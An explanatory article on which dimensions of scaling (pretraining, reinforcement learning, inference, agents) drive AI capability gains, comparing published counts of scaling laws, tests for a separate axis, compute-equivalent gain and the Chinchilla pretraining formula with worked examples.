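# Which dimensions of scaling drive gains in AI capability

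## The kinds of scaling and how they have been counted

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a system by putting more of something into it. Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer can make such a model larger, give it more text to learn from, or train it for longer by trial and error. Whoever runs the finished model can let it compute for longer on each task or have several copies work on the same task. An axis of scaling is a quantity that someone can raise by orders of magnitude, with capability rising as it does. People disagree about what else an axis requires and how many axes there are. Published counts range from one to four, and people who arrive at the same number do not always list the same axes.

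### Compute, tokens and scaling laws

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token from the ones before it, and writes by repeating that step. Its parameters are the numbers it uses to make predictions, which are adjusted during training. Large models have billions of parameters, and some have a trillion or more. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers.

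Processing a token usually takes more compute in a model with more parameters. Training compute therefore grows with model size and the number of tokens in the training text, while the compute used to produce an answer grows with model size and the number of input and output tokens. Many recent models weaken the link between size and compute per token by using a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks.

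The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* illustrate the quantities with a person who reads a book every day for 70 years, or about 25,000 books. At 100,000 tokens per book, that is 2.5 billion tokens. Reading a training text of one trillion tokens would take 400 such lifetimes.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from the amount of an input. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training (the stages of training after the first) at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives the strict definition in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, an interview from February 2026. He defines a scaling law as a power law that relates a combination of compute and data to how accurately the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen.

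Suppose, as an invented example of a power law, that a model's prediction error is 3.00 after one unit of training compute and falls by a tenth with every tenfold increase in compute. The error is then 2.70 at 10 units, 2.43 at 100 and 2.19 at 1,000. The formula is error = 3 × C^(−0.046), where C is compute. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If both axes are logarithmic, the four errors lie on a straight line, which a developer can extend to 10,000 units to estimate the result before paying for the run. It is easy to overlook on such a chart that the first reduction of a tenth took 9 additional units of compute and the third took 900.

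People also use "scaling law" more loosely. Lambert points out that when OpenAI introduced o1, it showed performance rising steadily as reinforcement learning compute grew on a logarithmic scale. The vertical axis showed performance on a linear scale instead of the error in predicting text. For example, a score might rise from 40 to 50 to 60 percent as compute goes from 1 to 10 to 100. Lambert separates the technical law, which he thinks still holds, from what users get out of it.

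### One model, from pretraining to use by an agent

Ai2's Olmo 3 is a useful example because Lambert worked on it and speaks openly about what it took to build. It has about 30 billion parameters, and he calls it "not a big model".

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. A developer can increase the number of parameters, the amount of text, or both. Lambert says renting the cluster to train Olmo 3 cost about two million dollars, including engineering problems and repeated runs, and he recalls a figure of about five million for pretraining at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The developer pays for pretraining once, before anyone uses the model. But a larger model also costs more to run each time it is used, which Lambert gives as a reason for developers to want smaller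 models.

Pretraining produces a base model. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher in the same interview, says a base model has knowledge but cannot necessarily solve a user's most complex tasks, and that later training unlocks the ability to use that knowledge.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one such later stage. The model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be an automatic check of whether the answer is correct or the code passes a test. Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable. Lambert describes two sets of GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. The "actors" generate attempts and can be in different parts of the world, while the "learner" computes the updates and needs a tightly connected cluster.

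Here a developer can increase the number of problems, the number of attempts, or the training time. Ai2 had a deadline of about 20 November 2025 and gave post-training five days, which Lambert says would have been very long in 2024 for a model of this size. It then ran the RL for another three and a half weeks, found the model "notably better", and released the updated version in December. Ai2 again did the extra computation before release, for the benefit of all later users.

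After training, the parameters are fixed and spending moves to inference, which means running the finished model. Scaling now means generating more tokens on each problem. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or intermediate working, before its answer, and Lambert says this can take seconds, minutes or even hours. The company that serves the model pays for every query and recovers the money through subscriptions or usage fees.

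Raschka compares the costs of scaling pretraining and inference. More pretraining is a fixed cost, and the model keeps the added capability for as long as anyone uses it. More inference adds nothing to the training cost but makes each query more expensive. He says that if a developer expects to replace a model in half a year, it may not be worth spending another $5, $10 or $100 million on training when perhaps $2 million spent on user queries would give the same performance, though this depends on the number of users. At the largest companies, running models costs more than training them. Lambert estimates that a thousand GPUs rent for about $100,000 a day and that serving a mass audience takes billions of dollars of compute.

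The last stage is putting the model into an agent, a loop in which it acts, observes the result and chooses its next action. The surrounding software, or scaffold, gives it tools such as a search engine or a command line. Lambert describes a model that tries a tool, reads the result, tries another, and checks whether the problem is solved. This setup makes it possible to increase the number of steps, the range of tools, the amount of material the model rereads at each step, and the number of agents.

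NVIDIA analysed a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to *Building for the rising complexity of agentic systems with extreme co-design*, daily.dev's summary of NVIDIA's post, the session made 283 requests to the model, and the text supplied to the model grew from 15,000 to 156,000 tokens. The summary puts token use at up to 15 times that of ordinary chat. The user or the user's employer pays for this on each task. Running the tools adds a separate cost, since a web browser or a test suite runs largely on ordinary processors (CPUs).

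All the model calls in such a session are inference. The counts differ, among other things, on whether the loop, the tools and the additional agents are a further kind of scaling.

### From one axis to four

The oldest count recognizes one kind of scaling. In *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, an early 2025 article for the chipmaker NVIDIA, Briski describes a field that for years worked from one idea: a model improves as its developer adds parameters, training data and compute. These three ingredients are not independent, because a developer with a fixed budget of training compute has to divide it between a larger model and more data. The lecture notes on scaling laws ask how to make this split "compute-optimal". AWS Labs, which publishes technical material for Amazon's cloud customers, summarizes the older view as "spend more compute on pre-training and capabilities rise".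 It traces the evidence to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found power-law trends in prediction error as parameters, data and training compute grew.

Briski counts three "distinct laws": pretraining scaling, post-training scaling and test-time scaling, which she also calls "long thinking". She includes in post-training scaling RL, fine-tuning on specialised data, the use of synthetic data, distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one), and even pruning and quantization, which make a model cheaper to run.

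She estimates that developing an "ecosystem" of derivative models could take around 30 times the compute of the original pretraining, so her figure for post-training adds up the work of many organisations on many models. Her figure for test-time scaling covers a single hard query, which can need more than 100 times the compute of one pass through a traditional model. She lists two techniques under both post-training and test-time scaling: best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest, and search over possible lines of reasoning.

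A year later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, counted four kinds of scaling. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, Fridman lists them as pretraining, post-training, test time and agentic scaling, and Huang discusses them in that order. He describes pretraining as reading and inference as thinking, which he says is harder. After test time, he says, "the next scaling law is the agentic scaling law". He says starting more agents is "kind of like multiplying AI", and compares it to enlarging his company, which is far easier to do by hiring employees than by scaling himself.

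Just before this in the transcript, Huang describes an agentic system that, "during test time", does research, consults databases and uses tools. He then says that one of the most important things it does is start sub-agents, and he bases the fourth law on those sub-agents. Tools are therefore part of his description of an agent at work, but he gives them no law of their own. He adds that agents produce new data and experience, the best of which goes back into pretraining and post-training, so that in the end intelligence will "scale by one thing, and that's compute". Although his list of scaling laws is the longest, he thus also reduces scaling to a single quantity, which is compute spent anywhere, whereas the older view meant training compute.

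The company's other publications are less consistent about the number of scaling laws. In NVIDIA's (2026) transcript of his conference keynote on 16 March 2026, the narration of a video still refers to "three scaling laws in full steam" and adds "and now Agentic systems". An NVIDIA product description refers to "the four scaling laws of AI", and Computer Weekly (2026) reported from the conference that agentic scaling was the "fourth scaling law", linking it to both tool use and agents that communicate with one another. Another NVIDIA post says that agents have expanded inference from single exchanges to long workflows with tools and sub-agents.

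The classification of RL also varies. Briski placed it under post-training, but a 2026 NVIDIA post on a new processor describes post-training only as instruction tuning and a rebalancing of hardware, and says separately that "agentic AI and reinforcement learning scale actions". By July, RL was back under post-training. Tarre (2026), in *NVIDIA touts Vera Rubin for agentic AI post-training*, reports NVIDIA's argument that post-training is becoming a continuous workload because agents have to plan, use tools and respond to failures while in operation.

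NVIDIA sells the hardware that all of these axes require. It describes a rack of 72 GPUs as built for the four laws, and on the same product page it offers a rack of CPUs that can run more than 22,500 environments at once for RL or agents. Huang said in the keynote that he could see at least $1 trillion of demand through 2027, and Briski wrote that test-time scaling "will drive further demand for accelerated computing".

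Lambert also counts three kinds of scaling, but his list is different. His axes are pretraining, which covers model and dataset size; RL, or how long the trial-and-error learning runs; and inference, which is "letting the model generate more tokens on a specific problem". Briski's second law includes RL as one of several techniques, whereas Lambert makes it a separate axis and leaves out the rest of post-training. He regards tool use as a consequence of scaling. Longer inference made it possible, he says, and it is "almost entirely downstream" of RL with verifiable rewards, through which models learned the skill easily. He does not count groups of agents as an axis.

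Raschka prefers "two knobs", training and inference. Training then includes pretraining, mid-training and post-training, in that order. His division matches how the money is spent, since training is a fixed cost and inference is a cost per query.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* (2025), starts with a different list: training data, training compute and test-time compute, which includes both reasoning models and agentic workflows. He then argues for running agents in parallel to limit waiting time. A reasoning model generates its tokens one after another, and most agentic workflows also start out sequential, so better results take longer to arrive. Parallel agents can use many more tokens without making the wait much longer, and falling token prices make this affordable.

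Ng calls parallel agents "an important new direction for scaling up AI". His examples are research agents that read many web pages at once, programming agents that work on different parts of the same code, and pairs in which one agent does a long computation while the other keeps the user informed. He acknowledges that tasks are hard to divide among agents, as they are among human engineers, but expects that a very large number of agents will be able to work together productively. He gives no formula for how much each additional agent contributes.

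The table sets the counts side by side. "Not placed" means that the author gives the item no position in the count.

| Count | What it lists | RL | Inference | Tools | Groups of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: the older view, as Briski and AWS Labs describe it | Training compute, divided between model size and data | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed |
| Three: Briski | Pretraining, post-training, test-time | Within post-training | Own law (test-time) | Not placed | Not placed |
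| Four: Huang, on the Lex Fridman Podcast | Pretraining, post-training, test-time, agentic | Not named in his account of the four | Own law (test-time) | Part of an agent's work during test time | Own law (agentic) |
| Three: Lambert, on the Lex Fridman Podcast | Pretraining, RL, inference | Own axis | Own axis | A skill that models acquire through RL and use during inference | Not placed |
| Two: Raschka, on the Lex Fridman Podcast | Training, inference | Within training | Own knob | Not placed | Not placed |
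| Three and a further direction: Ng | Training data, training compute, test-time compute; then parallel agents | Not placed | Test-time compute, including agentic workflows | Only in examples, such as fetching web pages | The further direction |

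## What makes something a separate axis

Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a separate axis of scaling, and people who announce a new scaling law rarely say which standard they have in mind. This is one reason the counts run from one to four. Their arguments do suggest four tests:

1. Independence: someone can raise the input by orders of magnitude while the other inputs stay fixed.
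2. Prediction: the return follows a curve, so results from small amounts of spending predict results from larger amounts.
3. Equal budget: spending on the input gives more than spending the same amount on an existing axis.
4. Separate constraint: the input has its own limiting resource, or people pay for it in a different way.

An input can pass some of these tests and fail others, so two people can agree on the facts about it and still disagree on whether it is an axis.

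### Which claims rest on which test

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a paper on agents that operate websites, relies on independence. Earlier work on test-time compute had mostly increased the number of tokens an agent writes at each step. The paper instead increases the maximum number of steps, which it calls "A New Dimension of Agent Scaling". It argues that an agent cannot learn what is on an unopened page by thinking longer, whereas extra steps let it gather information, go back and try again. The experiments used WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop and a forum, and allowed 30 steps where most tasks need about 6, a fivefold margin that is well short of the orders of magnitude the test requires.

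Agents' accuracy may not keep rising if they take many more steps. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models with increasing limits on the text that builds up over a session, including everything the agent has written and every result it has read. Accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and for some agents it fluctuated or fell from the start. The longer history interfered with the agents' reasoning, so they failed problems they had solved under a smaller limit.

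Independence is also part of the case for treating RL as its own axis. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and RL compute alone drove 18 months of gains. If the firm is right, OpenAI came close to running the independence test, since it kept pretraining fixed while scaling up RL. But OpenAI presumably also improved its methods and training problems during those months, so the amount of compute would not explain all of the gains.

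Pretraining has the strongest evidence of predictable gains, because researchers have published curves for it over many orders of magnitude of compute. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that RL, by contrast, has no publicly known scaling law. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers that other companies have shown scores on mathematics contests rising in line with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of RL tasks. The early claim for inference also rested on scaling laws. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote in its summary of an interview with o1's researchers that the model's inference-time results suggested "a new dimension" for improvement.

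It is hard to predict how much a group of agents will improve as more are added. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI researchers and outside observers have applied the term "scaling law" to swarms, which are large groups of agents working together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. But Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on such systems, said the company does not know whether 1,000 would have done nearly as well, because the comparison is too expensive to run. Without results for other group sizes, no one can plot how performance changes with the number of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam does find such curves in the experiments available so far. On his reading, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may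 stop altogether.

Most claims about groups of agents also don't establish whether a group beats a single agent given the same compute. Ten agents that each work as long as one agent use ten times the compute, so a better result may only show that more inference helps. When researchers equalise the compute, a single agent often does as well as the group. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes such a result for text-based reasoning, while its *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports anything from an 81 percent gain to a 70 percent loss from using a group at equal compute, depending on the task.

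NVIDIA arrives at its longer counts mainly by applying the separate-constraint test loosely. In Rev's transcript *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), Jensen Huang says that each phase, from pretraining to test-time thinking, needs an enormous amount of compute. NVIDIA's *Vera CPU Sets a New Standard for Agentic Workloads in AI Factories* opens with the statement that each wave of AI "has created a new scaling law". If using a lot of hardware is enough for a new kind of work to count as a scaling law, the list will grow with every popular new product, even if nobody fits a curve.

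A stricter version of the test separates methods by the resource that limits them. According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, a chain of thought is serial, so waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck, while other methods run in parallel. For example, a model can write one chain of 100,000 tokens or ten chains of 10,000 tokens in parallel. The number of tokens is the same, but the user waits about ten times longer for the single chain. Andrew Ng's case for parallel agents is based on this limit, while Sebastian Raschka separates training from inference because people pay for them differently.

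### Moving along a curve, shifting it and changing its slope

Much of the confusion over new axes comes from treating every improvement as the same kind of thing. An invented formula helps to separate them:

score = 10·log10(T) + 5·log10(I)

T is training compute and I is compute per task, both measured relative to a baseline system, which therefore scores 0. A system with ten times the baseline's training compute scores 10, and one with a hundred times scores 20. Ten times the compute per task adds 5. Both changes move the system along existing curves, because the developer or user uses more compute without changing the formula.

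Now suppose giving the model a calculator adds 6 points whatever the values of T and I. Getting the same gain from compute would require about 4 times the training compute (10^(6/10)) or about 16 times the inference compute per task (10^(6/5)). The calculator is valuable, but it shifts the curve only once, because installing it a second time adds nothing.

A different tool might raise the coefficient of 5 to 8. An agent that can run its own code might, for instance, make better use of a long session because it finds its errors as it goes. This changes the slope of an existing axis, and the benefit then depends on how much the user spends:

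| Compute per task | Points at coefficient 5 | Points at coefficient 8 | Gain | Training compute that would give the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 times |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 15 | 24 | 9 | 8 times |

At 100 times the baseline compute per task, this tool gives the same 6 points as the calculator. A researcher needs measurements at several compute levels to tell a shift from a change in slope. One who tests only at 100 times the baseline will badly underestimate or overestimate what the tool does at other levels.

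Neither tool adds a new input. Tool use would be one only if the formula needed another term, such as 4·log10(K), where K is the number of tool calls, and someone could vary K on its own. That is difficult because the model has to process what each call returns, so more calls normally mean more compute per task. An experimenter would have to hold compute per task (I) fixed, perhaps by cutting the model's thinking as the calls increase, and then see whether the score still rises with K. If it does not, tool calls are one use of compute per task.

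Real techniques also show the difference between slopes and shifts. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared two techniques on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They tested chain-of-thought prompting, which includes worked examples in the prompt so that the model reasons before it answers, and self-consistency, which samples five chains of thought and combines their answers. As models became more capable, the benefit of chain of thought grew much more strongly than that of self-consistency. Chain of thought therefore acted more like a change in slope, while self-consistency came closer to a shift.

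All of this assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which may not be true of real scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. The choice of scale can also make a shift look like a change of slope. Expressed as a percentage of problems solved, the 6-point gain from the calculator will look large for a middling model and tiny for one that already solves nearly everything. But a model with the calculator still matches one with 4 times the training compute on any scale that keeps the systems in the same order.

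### Compute-equivalent gain

This way of measuring improvements has a name, compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used it to compare techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as tools, prompts and agent scaffolds. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
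2. Measure the performance of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes compute-optimal training, so that a technique's gain excludes any improvement that better training would have given anyway. For the calculator in the example above, the answer is about 4.

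Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results alone, which usually gave only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It beat GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so the gain on those benchmarks is more than 20. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, even though its tools included a translation system, so the gain there is about 1.

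| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some benchmarks, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Verification: a second model rates 100 solutions and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
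| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |

A large gain in this table does not necessarily indicate a new axis, because it may come from the extra compute per use shown in the last column. Verification multiplied compute per use by about 200. In the invented formula, using 200 times the compute per task adds 11.5 points without any new technique, the same gain as from about 14 times the training compute. Compute-equivalent gain expresses a technique's benefit in units of training compute but does not subtract the extra compute the technique uses on every task, so it cannot show whether the technique passes the equal-budget test.

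The figures have other limits, most of which Davidson and colleagues discuss. A gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of gains on others, whereas extra pretraining tends to improve performance on many tasks. Each estimate applies to the model size used in the original experiment, but the gain can vary with size. Chain of thought, for example, usually helps larger models more. They also found smaller gains from chain of thought when they used data from newer models. They gave no figure for some agents, such as those that play Minecraft or run chemistry experiments, because a language model alone cannot do these tasks, however much compute is used to train it.

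These estimates are out of date because they cover GPT-3, PaLM and other models from before the first reasoning models, which write a chain of thought without any special prompt. The definition is still useful for comparing a tool, a prompt and a larger training run.

### The case for a single resource

Some people think counting axes misses the point. Amodei told Patel that he still holds a view he wrote down in 2017 under the title "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever new methods matter very little and that only about seven things matter a lot:

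- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two further items to do with keeping the calculation numerically stable

Amodei regards pretraining and RL as the same process with different objectives, and calls the supposed difference between them "a red herring". He recalls that GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of mostly fan fiction, did not generalise well to other text, and that generalisation began with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet. He thinks RL is repeating this pattern, as training began on mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks.

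Patel objects that companies are building separate training environments to teach models particular programs, such as Slack, which seems unnecessary if general learning ability is on its way. Amodei replies that developers gather many kinds of example for the same reason they do in pretraining, so that the model will generalise beyond them. If he is right, the number of environments matters in much the same way as the breadth of text does in pretraining. If generalisation is weak, developers will have to train each skill separately, and more compute will improve capability much less than his hypothesis suggests.

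His list has seven entries, though, and several of them, such as data quality and numerical stability, are better understood as conditions for compute to be effective than as quantities anyone would raise a thousandfold. Similar curves for pretraining and RL would not settle how many axes there are either. Both terms in the invented formula have the same logarithmic form, but their coefficients are 10 and 5, and a developer with a limited budget needs to know both.

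Lu (2026) reaches a similar position from theory in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*. He proposes reading the compute in the classical laws as "logical compute", an abstract measure of the model's work that leaves out most details of how the work is done. He argues that this abstraction is why the laws carry over from one way of building AI to another.

People make the same argument about inference alone, that it is another way to spend compute and not a new law. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, treats training and inference compute as tradeable and gives a rule for dividing a budget between them. If β orders of magnitude more training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the best share for training is α/(α + β). In the invented formula, half an order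 of magnitude more training compute gives 5 points, as does one order of magnitude more inference compute. So β is 0.5, α is 1, and the developer should spend two thirds of the budget on training and one third on running the model across all the tasks it will ever do. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, similarly describes longer chains of thought, scaffolds and multi-agent methods as ways to raise performance with more inference, and asks evaluators to report performance against compute instead of single scores.

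Raschka's distinction between fixed costs and costs per query also supports an argument against calling inference a new scaling law. Each tenfold increase in compute per task adds only as many points as the one before, and users pay for that compute again on every task, so they will stop increasing it much sooner than developers did with training. The term "scaling law" may therefore lead readers to expect a longer run of progress than inference can provide.

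This is a good argument about ordinary use, but it has two gaps. Someone with one very valuable problem may be willing to pay a thousand times the usual price for an answer. And a developer can use expensive inference to produce good solutions and then train the next model on them, which turns a cost per task into a one-time cost. The argument also starts from the fact that people pay for inference differently, which is the reason inference passes the separate-constraint test.

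### Several inputs, one measured capability

The number of abilities that benchmarks can distinguish also doesn't establish the number of inputs. The invented formula, for example, has two inputs but only one score. Real benchmark data look fairly similar, so we can infer less about the inputs from them than we might expect.

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation and was roughly an average of all the scores. The second emphasised mathematics and code,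 the third mainly programming, and the three together accounted for about 97 percent.

They describe the link to compute with this equation:

capability = θ·log(training compute) + ν

Each family has its own slope θ, which is how much it gains from more compute, and its own shift ν, which is where it starts. Within families trained in a consistent way, the first component followed this line closely. Developers who chose different data and methods therefore got different returns on their compute, but their models still varied along the same few dimensions. Agent skills also fitted the pattern. Using only weaker models, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from its scores on simpler tests.

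Their data end in 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into RL, but later data also show a strong common factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding and still 0.68 between categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component accounts for about half the variance in a larger set of scores. A second component, which is only borderline significant, separates models that are good at agent tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models, which dominate the agent end.

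The post offers two explanations for the single large component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve all of them at once. Both would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised RL environments also suggests a contingent world.

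Model release dates add to the problem. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any benchmark because its developer had more compute, more data and better methods, so comparing models over such a long period will produce high correlations between benchmarks whatever the inputs were. Even the number of components is uncertain. The *ADELE technical blog* says that one study found three factors in language-model scores and another found one, and attributes the difference to the choice of tests and models.

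Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it still follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell what would be unusual for a model.

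## Pretraining on more data with larger models

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers measure the error as loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50 percent, and 2.30 if the probability was 10 percent. No model can reach an average loss of zero, because most sentences could continue in more than one way.

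### The formula for loss and a worked budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss after training.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
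- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

The constants in the original paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from one of its charts and found that the formula fitted them poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the paper's two other methods pointed to about 20. With the corrected constants the formula also gives about 20:

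L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

To use the formula, a developer needs to know how much compute a training run uses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes another 4. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP in total.

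Suppose a developer has 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the training budget of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N, so C is 120N². N is then about 69 billion parameters, and D is about 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the corrected formula's predictions for this and other splits of the same budget between parameters and tokens.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Extra loss from model size | Extra loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
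|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.015 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.081 | 0.076 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.032 | 0.200 | 2.050 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same training compute as Gopher, beat it on nearly every benchmark, and needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

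The ratio of 20 to 1 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than this. The 10-billion-parameter model in the table is an example. A model of about 37 billion parameters could reach the same loss with a little over a quarter of the training compute, but it would need almost four times as much compute to process each token. For a model with millions of users, the compute saved in running the smaller model can easily exceed the extra compute used to train it.

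### Why the advice changed between 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their advice, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this advice, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Gopher both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that, for the same tenfold increase in compute, model size and training text should each grow about 3.2 times.

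Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, but the 2020 experiments had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of the run's length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 result and correcting one thing at a time. It tracked the exponent a in the relation N ∝ C^a, where 0.5 means that model size and text should grow equally.

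On one of its two datasets, the reproduction gave an exponent of 0.84. Counting the compute of the model's last layer, which the 2020 paper had left out, lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. The original warm-up was so long that small models reached their best token count before it ended. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run made little difference, giving 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size instead gave 0.50, without lowering the learning rate at all.

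*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the gap to how the 2020 paper counted parameters. It excluded embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but a big part of a tiny one. Pearce and Song started from the 2022 formula, excluded embeddings, and considered only models as small as those in the 2020 paper. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73.

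In both explanations, the error came from small models, where details that hardly matter at full size distorted the trend. Similar errors could affect other scaling laws, since developers use them to extrapolate from small runs to large ones. Loss kept falling as Kaplan and colleagues expected, but for two years developers built models that were too large for their compute budgets.

### Two inputs that have to grow together

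A developer can increase model size or the amount of training text alone, but this lowers the loss only so far. If the developer in the example keeps the text at 1.37 trillion tokens and enlarges the 70-billion-parameter model without limit, the extra loss from model size shrinks towards zero, but the 0.076 from limited text remains, so the loss can never fall below 1.893. Increasing both together reaches that level with about 60 times the original compute.

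Parameters and training tokens can be counted as two axes of scaling, or as one axis, pretraining compute, with a rule for dividing it between them. Loss follows a power law in each, but only while the other is plentiful, so Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers must scale them "in tandem".

### Why lower loss does not translate directly into task scores

The corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 1 percent below Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and the same in two. A developer could not have predicted the size of the average gain, or which scores would fall, from the two losses alone.

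Lower loss may not improve a model's score on a particular test, partly because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with that test. A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting punctuation, names or the layout of web pages. The answer to a mathematics problem may depend on a few tokens that barely affect the average.

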